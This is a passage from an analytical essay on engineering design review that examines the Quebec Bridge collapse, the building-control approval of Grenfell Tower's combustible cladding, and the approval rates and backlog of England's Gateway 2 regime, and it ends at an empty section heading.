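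Cooper had checked the assumed weight, but his method could not have exposed the error because it relied on Szlapka's figures. He asked Szlapka whether his staff had estimated the weight carefully, then added up the loads on Szlapka's diagram and found that the total agreed with Szlapka's estimate.

This was an execution error, because the design broke a written clause, and anyone with the finished drawings and enough time could have found it. Cooper learned of it from an inspector's report on the steel in February 1906, when six of the anchor arm's ten panels were already in place. He estimated that the stresses would rise by 7 to 10 per cent and let the work continue. After the collapse, the government hired a consulting engineer, C. C. Schneider, who calculated that the anchor arms' chords would have exceeded the specification's limits by 11 to 20 per cent in the finished bridge. The commission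 thought this error alone was serious enough to condemn the bridge. But the bridge fell before it was finished, when the chord that failed first was carrying less than its working load.

### How the chord failed

That chord was A9L, one of the lower chords of the anchor arm near the main pier. It was in compression and consisted of four upright ribs, built from riveted plates and joined by light diagonal bars called latticing. A thin strip of metal pressed at both ends buckles sideways at a much lower load than would crush it. The latticing has to hold the ribs in line so that they act as one thick column. In A9L the latticing was too weak, and the chord buckled. Its counterpart on the other side, A9R, buckled immediately afterwards, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*.

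The chords' latticing bore little relation to the load. Chord A9L had a cross-section of 781 square inches of steel and chord A1L had 301, yet the Royal Commission found that both had the same latticing. For their size, the Quebec chords also had less latticing and fewer rivets than the chords of earlier great bridges.

The latticing error is harder to classify. The designers broke no clause of the specification, because its few clauses on latticing came from small bridges and were useless at this scale. A requirement was missing, so this was partly a specification error, but a good designer would not have needed the requirement. Reviewers could see the lattice bars on the drawings, but it is disputed whether they could have known that the bars were too weak. The commission said that the profession had no generally accepted formula for latticing, while Schneider, in his report to the same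 government, insisted that engineers could calculate the forces accurately enough.

A test would have helped in either case. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* expresses amazement that nobody tested a member, given the high stresses and the lack of precedent. Phoenix had access to a large testing machine and used it on other parts of the bridge.

### If Schreiber had upheld the objection

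A lower stress limit would have required more steel. At 21,000 pounds per square inch, a chord with A9L's 781 square inches can carry 16.4 million pounds. At the Forth Bridge's limit of 17,000, it would need about 965 square inches to carry the same load, or 24 per cent more. Thicker ribs would have been harder to bend, and the wider margin would have absorbed much of the error in the dead load.

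But the extra steel would have added to the load, and Douglas's criticism, as the Royal Commission summarised it, did not concern the latticing. Designers who used the same latticing for 301 and 781 square inches of steel might well have used it for 965. It is also unclear whether returning to the 1898 limits would have added much steel. Szlapka had told Hoare that the difference between the two specifications was "very immaterial", though Szlapka wanted the amendments approved. If Schreiber had upheld the objection, the bridge would probably have been stronger, but it might still have fallen.

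The independent engineer had a better chance of preventing the collapse, because he would have examined the latticing and could have asked for the weights. But he might still have missed the fault. Schreiber meant to choose someone in New York, where many details of the Blackwell's Island Bridge were closer in proportion to Quebec's than to those of earlier bridges. A New York expert might therefore have thought the latticing was normal.

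### Deference to Cooper

The Royal Commission attributed the collapse to errors of judgement by Szlapka, who designed the chords, and Cooper, who approved them. It did not accuse either man of neglect, of lacking common professional knowledge or of trying to save money. It criticised the owner for making Hoare chief engineer, and blamed both Cooper and the owner for letting Cooper work without enough staff. Cooper was nearly seventy and in poor health, and he never visited the bridge while the steelwork was going up. He spent time on details that a junior could have handled, and had none left to question the data and theories behind the design.

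Engineers Ireland is harsher about money and quotes a judgement that almost every conflict between safety and economy ended in favour of economy. The commission had already addressed part of that charge, pointing out that the owner paid Phoenix by the pound, so Phoenix had no reason to make the bridge too light. However, paying by the pound did give the owner a reason to keep the weight down.

The commission criticized the government only mildly. It called the department's proceedings irregular, but found that Cooper had deserved the department's complete confidence. It said that an entirely novel problem calls for advice from several engineers, but also that the most competent engineers of the time would have endorsed relying on one man. In its summary of findings, the commission wrote that all interested parties accepted the specification without protest, which contradicts its own account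 of Douglas's report.

Cooper had written the amendments, so trusting his judgement was no check on them, though Schreiber's choice was reasonable if the only question was who knew more about great bridges. Szlapka said the amendments were not subject to his approval, Cooper took Szlapka's word for the weights, and the department treated Cooper's signature as practically final. Of the four outcomes of a review, this was the one in which a reviewer notices a fault and the design passes anyway. Schreiber could have withheld approval until Phoenix had tested a chord, without deciding which engineer knew more.

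Douglas had more influence earlier. In 1901 and 1902, when Phoenix was designing the short approach spans at either end of the bridge, the engineers departed from the original specification to meet his wishes. At that time the owner needed his approval before the department would authorise subsidy payments.

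## Grenfell Tower: plans checked against faulty guidance

At Quebec, a government engineer criticised a specification that a private consultant had amended, whereas a council surveyor in England usually checks plans against the government's own guidance. That guidance was wrong for years about the outer walls of tall buildings. On 14 June 2017, a fire that started in a kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, climbed the outside of the building and engulfed almost all of it within a few hours. It killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report government response*.

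The concrete tower was largely impervious to fire until contractors covered it with combustible cladding during a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016. A public inquiry published its final report on the disaster in September 2024. One of the report's seven volumes, *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), examines how the local council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, came to approve the work. The council had lost its paper file and the surveyor's notebooks, so the inquiry often had to rely on his memory alone for what he had read and asked.

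### The requirement, the guidance and the wall

The law sets a functional requirement, B4, that external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", having regard to the building's height, use and position. It does not specify any material or test. Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety, describes ways of meeting the requirement. Builders don't have to follow the guidance, and following it does not guarantee that they have met the requirement, but having followed it counts in their favour in a legal dispute.

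The edition in force during the refurbishment offered two routes for walls. A designer could rely on a full-scale fire test of the complete wall system, called BS 8414, if the results met published criteria. Otherwise the designer could choose the parts of the wall by rule. For a building as tall as Grenfell Tower there were three main rules:

- Above 18 metres, the outer surface needed a rating of Class 0 or a specified European class.
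- Any "insulation product, filler material" and the like had to be of limited combustibility.
- Cavity barriers had to interrupt the hidden gaps behind the cladding, including around windows.

Class 0 describes how a surface performs in small-scale fire tests. A panel can have a Class 0 surface and a core that burns fiercely. The Reynobond 55 PE panels on Grenfell Tower had a core of polyethylene, a plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The contractors fixed combustible foam insulation behind the panels, mostly Celotex RS5000 and in places Kingspan K15. The inquiry concluded that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

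Some participants argued after the fire that the guidance had ruled out the panels because polyethylene was a "filler". Moore-Bick and colleagues disagreed. They took the word in context to mean something like expanding foam that plugs a gap, and found no evidence that anyone in the industry had called a panel's core a filler before the fire. Beryl Menzies, the inquiry's expert on building control, thought the guidance required every part of the wall to be of limited combustibility, but the inquiry found nothing in the wording to support her.

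According to the inquiry, the design did not follow the guidance on insulation and cavity barriers, but the guidance did not forbid the most dangerous material on the building. This gap in the guidance was a specification error in a prescriptive rule. The inquiry concluded that Class 0 had never been an appropriate standard for such panels.

The guidance also contained a more fundamental error. It assumed that a fire would stay in the flat where it began, or at worst reach the one above, so everyone else could safely stay put. This was true of bare concrete towers, but it stopped being true when builders began to wrap towers in combustible materials, because a continuous combustible layer lets fire travel between flats that the concrete separates. As with Ariane 5, a specification remained in use after the conditions that made it safe had changed. Apart from the experts, no witness appeared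 to have recognised this, including those from the responsible government department. Nor did anyone seem to have considered whether a wall could pass BS 8414 and still spread fire too far for residents to stay put, so the full-scale test may have had the same weakness.

### Warnings from 1991 to 2016

In the first volume of their report, Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024) trace the history of the guidance. After a fire at Knowsley Heights in 1991, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), then the government's research body, recognised that small-scale tests like those behind Class 0 could not show how a whole wall would burn, but it did not tell the government. In December 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that the new large-scale test replace Class 0, and warned the government not to wait for a fire that killed people. The government did not act on the recommendation.

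In 2001 aluminium panels with polyethylene cores burned violently in a large-scale test. The department did not publish the results, warn the industry or find out how widely builders were using such panels. It reviewed Approved Document B in 2005 and 2006, but the wording on walls remained vague, and officials added ill-considered words late in the process without proper consultation. By 2013 the department knew that much of the industry misunderstood the guidance. By February 2016 it knew that some in the industry feared builders were routinely putting these panels on tall buildings in breach of B4.

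The inquiry gave several reasons why nobody corrected the guidance. The department had put one relatively junior official in charge of it. He did not report serious risks to his superiors, who did not supervise him properly. After privatising BRE in 1997, the department had narrowed the advice it sought from BRE and sometimes cut investigations short. BRE's reports on earlier fires were superficial and gave the impression that the rules were working. After a fatal fire at Lakanal House in 2009, a coroner recommended a review of the guidance, but ministers were then pursuing deregulation and officials did not treat the recommendation as urgent.

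The surveyor at Grenfell could not have learned of the unpublished 2001 test, but other warnings were public. In 2013 BRE warned in its guide to cladding, BR 135, that panels with good surface ratings could still carry fire up a building once they became involved in the fire. The Building Control Alliance, which represented people working in building control, issued a note in June 2014, two months before the council received the Grenfell application. The note explained that a surface rating does not show that a material is non-combustible. The simplest route it recommended was to use materials of limited combustibility throughout the cladding.

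### What the council received

A council's building control department had five weeks to pass or reject full plans, or two months if the applicant agreed. It could reject plans that were defective or showed a breach of the regulations. Its surveyors could also inspect the site, so they did not depend on documents alone.

The architects, Studio E, had no significant experience of recladding tall blocks of flats. They first approached the department in June 2012. On 31 October the project's fire engineers, Exova, sent it an outline fire safety strategy that did not mention the new cladding. The strategy had one sentence on external fire spread, in which Exova wrote that it considered the changes would have "no adverse effect" and would confirm this with an analysis in a later issue. Exova repeated the sentence in the second and third issues, in October and November 2013, but never produced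 the analysis.

Terence Ashton, who wrote all three, told the inquiry that nobody had given him details of the wall. In fact, the architects had copied him into an email with a link to a design report that named the proposed insulation, but he did not read it. He accepted that Exova should have pressed harder for information, but denied that it had abdicated its responsibilities. The architects took the sentence to mean that Exova had no immediate concern.

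A colleague of Ashton's added a paragraph pointing out that flats and other premises would share an escape stair, which the guidance did not endorse. According to Moore-Bick and colleagues, this irritated Ashton, who said he had already discussed the mixture of uses with the council's building control department and did not want to draw attention to it in case the department objected. Part of the warning stayed in the third issue, but the episode shows that the applicant's side decides what a document reviewer reads.

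Studio E submitted the full plans application on 4 August 2014, after some demolition had begun, and sent the drawings seven weeks later. Some were out of date and showed zinc panels, although the project team had been planning for months to use aluminium composite. They did not identify the type of panel or the insulation, and they showed no cavity barriers. The day after Studio E sent the drawings, the council's planning officers approved the Reynobond panels by name, but the architects did not tell building control.

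### From application to completion certificate

John Hoban, a senior surveyor with more than 25 years at the council, took over the project in late 2013. On 5 August 2014 he recorded on the department's computer system that he had asked for details of the work. The inquiry found no letter or email containing such a request. Hoban said he had asked repeatedly on site and had found out some things by looking. He had read the second issue of Exova's strategy and knew what it contained on external fire spread, but he did not ask for the missing analysis.

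Hoban asked Paul Hanson, the department's fire engineer, to comment on escape routes and access for firefighters. On 10 November Hanson replied that the department could not approve the proposals because they did not give the extraction rate of the smoke ventilation system. Hoban then consulted the fire brigade on those subjects, but not on external fire spread. On 18 November, before the brigade had replied, he told the architects that a formal decision would follow shortly. The inquiry found no evidence that the council ever sent it.

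Hoban said he had approved the plans on conditions, including that the façade comply with the section of Approved Document B on external walls. No copy of the conditions survives. Such a condition would only have restated the question the review was supposed to answer. In the inquiry's view, he should have required evidence that the wall met the functional requirement.

Hoban later received better information. In March 2015 he was sent the cladding contractor's specification, which listed Styrofoam in some of the panels between the windows. Styrofoam is not a material of limited combustibility. He told the inquiry he had probably not read the specification properly. Drawings sent the same month showed cavity barriers along floors and walls but none around the windows. Hoban said he had believed the window framework was steel and would act as a barrier, but the inquiry suspected that this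 explanation was an afterthought.

He tried to visit the site every month, but did not go between 15 May and 17 August 2015, while contractors were installing the cladding. He saw the composite panels on the building and was not surprised that they weren't zinc, because "things change". He had the council issue a completion certificate on 7 July 2016. He believed then that the building complied with the regulations, but later agreed that he should not have certified it.

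Hoban said that he had not rejected the application because he was trying to "work with" the applicant. His manager, John Allen, said that there was little point in rejecting incomplete plans, because work could continue anyway. The inquiry found this disturbing, since the council had a statutory duty to check the plans and the power to make an owner remove work that broke the regulations. Still, Allen had identified a practical weakness, because a refusal becomes more expensive for everyone as work proceeds. The same weakness was present at Quebec, where the factory made the steelwork before the government had approved it.

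### Certificates and tests

Product certificates let a reviewer rely on tests that someone else has examined. Hoban said he had looked at a certificate for the panels, probably only its first page, and had understood that they were Class 0. The inquiry considered this recollection unreliable because he had left it out of his written statements. For the insulation, he said he had looked at the websites of Celotex and Local Authority Building Control (LABC), a body that council building control departments had set up and that also certified products. He accepted the claim that RS5000 was suitable for tall buildings. Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector ‘fell below the standards of a competent surveyor’* reported his evidence that he had not read either product's specification in full.

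Moore-Bick and colleagues found that the manufacturers knew the claims were misleading. Arconic, which made the panels, had held test data since early 2005 showing that they reacted very dangerously to fire when folded into cassettes, the hanging form later used at Grenfell. It concealed this from the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certification body. In 2008 the board accepted tests of a different product and certified that the panel "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface".

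Celotex passed a BS 8414 test in May 2014 with a wall that had fire-resistant boards in critical places, and BRE's test report did not mention them. Kingspan sold K15 for tall buildings on the basis of one 2005 test, even though it changed the product the following year and later tests were disastrous. These are the findings of an inquiry that by law could not rule on civil or criminal liability. Before publishing, the inquiry wrote to 247 people and organisations it was inclined to criticise, and it modified some conclusions after reading their replies.

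Nobody could have discovered the cassette data or the extra boards by reading the certificates, but a careful reader could have seen that the certificates did not cover the wall at Grenfell. Paul Hyett, the inquiry's architecture expert, first thought that a competent architect could rely on the front page of the panel certificate. He changed his mind while giving evidence, because that page directed readers to a later section on fire. Readers could have learned there that the certificate applied to panels of a different colour and finish from Grenfell's, and that Arconic made a fire-retardant version, which should have prompted them to ask about the ordinary one.

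Much the same was true of the insulation. A BS 8414 result applies only to the complete wall that the laboratory tested, and the wall described in Celotex's product literature differed from Grenfell's. Hoban accepted that not comparing the two was a serious failing. But nobody told him that Kingspan foam had replaced some of the Celotex, so a document check could not have found that substitution.

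Accurate evidence did not always help either. The council received a test report on the dampers, the flaps meant to stop smoke leaking from extraction shafts into the lobbies. The manufacturer claimed in its brochure that the dampers had been fully tested, but the laboratory had recorded "0 minutes" for smoke leakage, meaning they failed immediately. Hanson had looked at the product literature and considered the dampers acceptable. The inquiry could not tell whether they let extra smoke into the lobbies on the night of the fire.

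Hoban thought interpreting fire tests was a fire engineer's job, and Allen's deputy agreed that surveyors lacked the expertise to challenge a product's certification. Allen and Menzies disagreed, and the inquiry sided with them. Menzies was the only independent expert on building control whose evidence the inquiry considered, so its view of what a competent surveyor should have done depends heavily on her evidence. Nobody challenged that evidence, and the council admitted that its officers had fallen below a reasonable standard.

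### One surveyor and 120 projects

In September 2013 the council restructured building control and substantially reduced its staff. It also began allocating work by area, regardless of a project's size or difficulty. Hoban had never worked on the recladding of a residential tower. He recalled overseeing between 120 and 130 projects, and an architect remembered him mentioning hundreds. Divided equally among 120 projects, a 40-hour week allows 20 minutes for each.

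Hoban came in at weekends, and in April 2015 he took on another area. He prioritised other work and later wished he could have spent more time on Grenfell. Allen denied Hoban's workload had increased substantially, and said he had offered help and reassigned some projects. But Allen's notes, which he disclosed only after giving evidence, show that he knew Hoban was struggling to carry out site visits between May 2014 and October 2015. Moore-Bick and colleagues held Hoban primarily responsible for the department's failure, but found that excessive work and poor management had played a significant part.

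Hoban needed more knowledge as well as more time. He had not read BR 135, did not know of the Building Control Alliance's note, and did not know how a polyethylene core would react to fire. The department had not trained him in recladding tall buildings. Some of his colleagues had useful information. On 31 December 2013 Hanson sent Allen a guide warning that manufacturers wrongly used "Class 0" to mean fireproof. In October 2015 Allen's deputy heard at a meeting of London surveyors that Kingspan had confirmed its insulation was combustible. The inquiry found no sign that the department had a reliable way to pass such warnings to the surveyor who needed them.

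Hoban also trusted the other professionals, but they were relying on someone else to check the wall. The architects thought building control was mainly responsible for confirming compliance, and Exova assumed designers would choose suitable materials.

### Which faults a reader could have found

| Fault | Type | Where a competent reader could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of external fire spread | Incomplete design | All three issues of the fire strategy |
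| Panel and insulation not identified | Incomplete design | Drawings of September 2014 |
| Combustible foam insulation | Design broke the guidance | Product literature, after asking for the name, or on site |
| Styrofoam in window panels | Design broke the guidance | Cladding specification of March 2015 |
| No cavity barriers around windows | Design broke the guidance | Drawings of March 2015 |
| Panels judged only by their surface | Error in the guidance | Industry guidance, read against the functional requirement |
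| Assumption that fire stays in one flat | Error in the guidance | Nowhere in the file; only by questioning the basis of the guidance |
| Concealed cassette tests and extra boards | Misleading product evidence | Nowhere in the file |

A reader who only compared the file with the guidance would have had ample grounds to refuse approval. Menzies thought the information on escape routes alone justified rejection. Most of the faults in the file were visible. Reviewers noticed at least two of them, the missing analysis of fire spread and the missing smoke extraction rate, but the project went ahead anyway.

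Even if the council had enforced every rule, the architects could have replaced the foam with mineral wool, added the cavity barriers and submitted the same panels with their Class 0 certificate. On the inquiry's reading of the guidance, the surveyor would then have had no reason to object. The wall would have been safer, but it would still have had the panels that did most to spread the fire.

To reject the panels, Hoban would have had to ask whether the wall met the functional requirement, whatever the guidance allowed. He had the authority to do this because the guidance was not binding, but he would have found it difficult to win the argument against an applicant with a certificate and the government's own text. The alliance's note of June 2014 would have made the argument easier to win, but he did not know about it.

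Comparing a design with earlier projects can expose an unusual floor load, but it makes an error look normal when a whole industry has made it. The inquiry thought it quite likely that someone from the cladding contractor had told Hoban that similar materials were already on other towers, and that this reassured him. Studio E argued in its defence that reputable architects had presumably worked on the many buildings with similar materials. The inquiry replied that the possible misuse of materials elsewhere was no guide to the proper standard.

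### Changes to the guidance

The government has since banned metal composite panels with unmodified polyethylene cores from external walls at any height. For buildings over 18 metres, it also banned wall materials that fall below European class A2-s1, d0. Materials that meet this class are broadly those of limited combustibility. A document reviewer can easily apply these rules, provided the product evidence is honest. Higher-risk buildings in England now also go through a stricter approval stage called Gateway 2.

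Moore-Bick and colleagues wanted Approved Document B completely overhauled, revised at least every year, and clearly marked with a statement that following it does not necessarily satisfy the law. According to the Building Safety Regulator, which carries out the reviews, the government committed in December 2024 to keep the document under continuous review. One aim is to spot early when new materials and construction methods challenge the guidance, which the department had failed to do when combustible cladding became common.

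On 25 March 2026 a minister announced a consultation on further amendments to Approved Document B (UK Parliament, *Approved Document B Consultation*, 2026). In it, the Building Safety Regulator (2026) proposed clarifying how the guidance applies to work on existing buildings, such as the work at Grenfell. The consultation closed on 17 June. The regulator's *Review of Approved Document B* left two of the inquiry's recommendations on the guidance for later.

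The current text, on the UK government's *Fire safety* page, is still the 2019 edition, with amendments from 2020, 2022, 2025 and 2026 and others that take effect in 2029. Under a transitional rule reported by the trade body FIS (2024), a project can keep to the text as amended in 2022 if the applicant gave notice or submitted full plans before 30 September 2026 and the work is sufficiently advanced within 18 months of that date. Reviewers will therefore work with two versions until at least March 2028. If the new version corrects a fault in the old one, a reviewer checking an older project will have to rely on the functional requirement to object to that fault.

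## England's Gateway 2: a stricter review and its queue

After the Grenfell fire, England introduced a rule that no one may start building a high-rise block of flats until the Building Safety Regulator has approved the design. The rule took effect on 1 October 2023. This approval, called Gateway 2, is also required for most work on existing high-rise blocks. The government's *Preparing information for a building control approval application* defines a higher-risk building as one with at least seven storeys or a height of at least 18 metres that contains two or more homes, a hospital or a care home.

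Under the old system, builders could carry on while a council was still checking their plans. The regulator can now refuse a building before construction starts, but a slow review holds up the whole project.

### What the applicant submits and who reads it

An applicant must state the building's height, the number of storeys and flats, and the intended use of each storey, which is what the reviewer of the archive floor needed to know. The applicant submits the plans with a statement of how the design complies with the Building Regulations, a fire and emergency file, a declaration that the people involved are competent, and plans for controlling construction and managing later changes.

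The Building Safety Regulator's (2026) tables for March to May list three core specialists in a full review team: a registered building inspector, a fire engineer and a structural engineer. This mix of specialists resembles the scenario method from the reading experiments. When applicants support their fire strategy with computational fluid dynamics, a computer simulation of how smoke and heat move, the regulator brings in further specialists to evaluate it.

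Most of the specialists work for other organisations. Since September 2025 the regulator has also sent bundles of applications to engineering firms, a process it calls batching. A firm typically returns its assessment in four or five weeks, and the regulator's own staff consider it before deciding.

The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported in its April to June tables that 335 people, 220 of them from outside the regulator, worked on applications in the week of 22 June 2026, when 1,505 applications were in progress. If every application needed three outside specialists, each specialist would have had about 20 cases. This is a rough figure, because many of them work part-time and some cases need fewer than three, but it is far below the Grenfell surveyor's 120.

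### Four official outcomes

Applicants can withdraw at any point. Otherwise an application ends in one of four ways:

- Invalid: the application lacks basic information that the law requires. Staff check only that all the documents are there, which normally takes about a week, and nobody assesses the design.
- Rejected: the application was complete enough to assess, but the regulator found a legal ground for refusing it.
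- Approved: work can start.
- Approved with requirements: there was a ground for refusal, but the applicant agreed in writing to meet set requirements after work starts.

The regulator has limited discretion to refuse an application. Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023), it must approve an application unless a listed ground applies. *Chapter 7 gateways building control approval new HRBs existing HRBs*, a guide by the law firm Devonshires, summarises the grounds: the application lacks the required contents, gives too little detail to show whether the work would break the Building Regulations, shows that it would break them, or describes inadequate procedures for ensuring compliance.

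These grounds let a reviewer act on some specification errors. The Building Regulations include functional requirements such as B4 on external walls, so the regulator can refuse a wall that follows the official guidance but would still spread fire. But a reviewer who believes a functional requirement is too weak cannot refuse an application for that reason.

Approval with requirements partly restores the old arrangement, because construction starts before the reviewer has seen everything. A requirement to submit a specific calculation before a specific stage of work would be more useful than the condition the Grenfell surveyor recalled imposing on the façade.

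The statutory deadline is 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one. Up to March 2025 the regulator decided 45 per cent of applications in time, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025). For remediation, which includes replacing dangerous cladding, it decided 2 per cent in time. The overall figure probably overstates the regulator's speed, because invalid applications counted as decisions and seldom took long. Meeting the eight-week limit still seemed notable in August 2026, when the regulator announced that some hospital projects had done so, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026).

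### From 31 per cent to 92 per cent

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the Building Safety Regulator approved 31 per cent of the applications it closed. The other 69 per cent were invalid, withdrawn or rejected. Its *Building control approval application data* (2026) reports an approval rate of 92 per cent for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. Part of the difference comes from a change in which applications are counted. The February 2026 edition removed invalid applications from the percentages, and later tables also leave out withdrawn ones.

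In the table below, "decisions" means approvals and rejections only. The last column divides approvals by all closed applications, as the regulator did at first. Each row from 2026 covers 12 weeks.

| Period | Decisions | Approval rate | Invalid or withdrawn | Approvals as share of all closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to March 2025 | not comparable | not comparable | included in the 69% | 31% |
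| To 29 March 2026 | 284 | 67% | 326 | 31% |
| To 1 May 2026 | 323 | 71% | 298 | 37% |
| To 30 May 2026 | 358 | 75% | 396 | 36% |
| To 1 August 2026 | 349 | 82% | 300 | 44% |
| To 1 November 2026 | 403 | 92% | not in the bulletin | unknown |

The March row comes from tables by the Building Safety Regulator (2026). On the original basis, an application was no more likely to succeed in early 2026 than in the system's first 18 months. If about 300 applications were again invalid or withdrawn in the period to November, the comparable figure would be 53 per cent.

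Excluding applications that failed the initial check puts the early approval rate of 31 per cent on nearly the same basis as the new figure. The regulator said that these made up about 40 per cent of unsuccessful applications, which is about 28 per cent of all those it closed. Without them, the early rate would have been about 43 per cent, so the rise to 92 per cent is real but smaller than a rise from 31.

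Some reports have confused these measures. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026) gives 298 invalid or withdrawn applications for the period to 1 May. *BSR Update* (2026), from the roofing trade body NFRC, describes them as almost half of all submissions. They were 48 per cent of the 621 applications the regulator closed, but 40 per cent of the 740 it received. For the period to 1 August, FIS counts 340 decisions, while the regulator counts 349. FIS's four categories add up to 340, so it may have left out nine transitional cases, which the regulator inherits when a private inspection firm stops trading.

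The regulator's own comparisons also need checking. Its November bulletin compares the 95 per cent approval rate for new buildings with a rate of 32 per cent a year earlier. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data August to November 2025* (2025) shows that the 32 per cent was for remediation and counted invalid and withdrawn applications. Without those, the rate was 42 per cent. In August the regulator also credited its Innovation Unit, the team that has handled new buildings since August 2025, with raising its approval rate from 39 per cent. But the unit had not approved anything before December 2025, so the 39 per cent must be the rate for the system it replaced.

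### How long the queue is

On 1 May 2026 the regulator had 1,367 live applications, on the figures first published, and it had closed 621 in the previous 12 weeks. At that pace, clearing the queue would take

12 × 1,367 / 621 ≈ 26 weeks,

if no new applications arrived. But 740 had arrived in the same 12 weeks, about ten a week more than the regulator closed.

This calculation treats every closed application as the same amount of work, although nearly half of them were invalid or withdrawn. The invalid ones leave within about a week, so few of the 1,367 in the queue can have been about to leave that way. Most needed a full decision, and the regulator had made only 323 of those:

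12 × 1,367 / 323 ≈ 51 weeks.

That estimate is too pessimistic because applicants withdraw some cases, but it better reflects the outstanding work. The median approval in the tables to the end of May took 32 weeks, between the two estimates.

The size of the queue is also uncertain. The official tables published a month later put the number in progress in the week of 27 April at 1,527, and the next edition put it at 1,546 for the same week. Neither edition explains the change. With 1,527 in progress, the second calculation gives 57 weeks.

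By 1 November the queue stood at 1,687 applications, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). The regulator was making decisions a quarter faster than in the spring, so the same calculation gives 50 weeks. Developers had hurried to apply before a new building levy began on 1 October. They submitted 64 applications for new buildings and conversions in September and six in October.

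A slow decision on remediation can endanger people, as a false pass can, because it keeps them in a building already known to be dangerous. In late 2025 the House of Lords' Industry and Regulators Committee warned that delays had severely damaged the viability of high-rise housing and had left residents in unsafe buildings for longer, according to Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026). The regulator replied that fixing dangerous cladding quickly was a priority, and pointed to a new enforcement unit.

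Developers complained that the regulator was missing its own forecasts. In October 2025 it expected to decide 77 of its 91 oldest applications for new buildings by the end of November, but it decided 29, according to Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* (2025). Dominic Curran of the British Property Federation, which represents property companies, noted that the number of homes awaiting a decision had risen from 55,000 to 61,000 in a month. The regulator answered that old cases were complex and that the growing number of applications suggested confidence in its service. Both points may be true, but the queue will still grow if applications arrive faster than the regulator can decide them.

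### Reasons for rejection

The regulator has analysed 42 per cent of the applications it rejected after the initial check in its first 18 months. Most had more than one fault, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Published reason | Existing buildings | New buildings | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little detail | 89% | 73% | Missing information |
| Legal requirements for approval not met | 80% | 73% | Unclear; overlaps with the other reasons |
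| Proposed work would break the Building Regulations | 50% | 45% | Mostly execution errors |
| Application covered only a small part of the planned work | 43% | not given | Missing information |
| Inadequate account of how changes would be managed | not given | 27% | Missing information |

Missing information was the most common problem. In about half of the rejected applications, the reviewers also found proposed work that would break a stated requirement, so they checked more than whether the applications were complete.

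The published categories don't include one for specification errors. If a reviewer refused a wall that followed the guidance but would have spread fire, the regulator would presumably have recorded it as a breach of the Building Regulations, along with ordinary mistakes. So we can't tell from the figures whether reviewers found any errors in the guidance. A regulator could easily find out by asking reviewers to record, for each breach, whether the design had followed the relevant guidance. Several breaches by designs that followed the same paragraph of guidance would suggest that the paragraph was wrong.

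Software that compares drawings with a code might find execution errors and missing items faster, but it would repeat any error in the code. A program that applied the Class 0 rule would have accepted Grenfell's panels. If its developers measured its accuracy against the same code, they would count that as correct.

### Why more applications now succeed

The regulator attributes the rise in approvals to better applications and improvements in its own work. The remediation figures are the most useful for testing this, because few applications were invalid or withdrawn. There were only 12 to 19 in each 12-week period for which the 2026 figures give a count, too few to affect the approval rate much. Among remediation applications that were either approved or rejected, the approval rate was about 42 per cent in autumn 2025, 61 per cent in March 2026, 79 per cent in May, 85 per cent in August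 and 93 per cent in November.

Results from the initial check show little sign that applications have improved, though they may well have. About 28 per cent of all closed applications failed it in the first 18 months, and 43 per cent (273 of 639) in the 12 weeks to 25 February 2026. Stricter checking, or a larger share of small refurbishment projects, could explain the increase. In the period to 1 August, 257 of the 300 invalid or withdrawn applications were for internal refurbishments. Removing the worst of these applications early could raise the approval rate for such projects even if the rest did not improve.

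New guidance came too late to explain much of the rise. The regulator published guidance on remediation in April 2026, and on 22 June it set out the level of detail it expected and the common shortfalls. The median time to a decision on remediation was 32 weeks in the period to 1 November, so most applicants who received decisions in that period had applied before either document appeared. Some may have used the guidance to improve applications already under review.

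More staff would speed up decisions, but could turn rejections into approvals only indirectly, by giving reviewers time to ask for missing information. The regulator has moved in that direction. In February 2026 it said that it kept working towards approval of new buildings when applicants had not provided enough evidence after 12 weeks, and that it felt responsible for getting old applications "across the line" as far as was reasonable.

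This can be good reviewing. If an engineer questions a calculation and the applicant corrects the design, the fault is fixed, whereas a rejection may only send the same design back to the queue. But the surveyor at Grenfell also tried to "work with" the applicant, though Gateway 2 gives reviewers a stronger position than he had. The published figures do not show how often applicants changed the design and how often they only supplied more documents.

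The order in which decisions arrive also affects the rejection rate. According to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) for May, reviewers often reject an application early, while approvals take longer. A new process therefore begins with many rejections. Of the decisions on remediation applications that had gone through batching, 70 per cent were rejections by late March and 51 per cent by the end of May. Some of the rise in approvals would have happened even if neither the applications nor the standard had changed.

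Conditional approval is more common for new buildings than for other work. By the end of May, the regulator had approved 28 per cent of batched new-building cases outright and another 35 per cent with requirements. The corresponding figures were 39 and 6 per cent for remediation, and 56 and 1 per cent for refurbishment. More than half of the decisions in the period to November concerned internal refurbishment, so conditional approvals are unlikely to account for most of the 92 per cent, unless the regulator has since started using them much more widely.

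The remaining possibility is that reviewers now accept designs that they would once have rejected. The regulator denies putting speed before safety, but it has set a minimum target of 65 per cent for remediation approvals in 2026. This is an odd target for a safety regulator, because the right approval rate depends on how many designs are safe. The regulator has also adopted conventions to settle technical disputes between experts. These may have stopped reviewers from demanding more than the law requires, in which case some earlier rejections were wrong. They may also have lowered the standard, or led every reviewer to make the same mistake.

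An experiment could distinguish these explanations. The regulator could take applications from 2024 and 2026, remove the dates and outcomes, and have the same independent team assess them all. If the newer designs were better, the team would find fewer faults in them. If the team found similar faults in both groups but the regulator had approved far more of the newer ones, its standard would have fallen.

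### What the figures can't show about false passes

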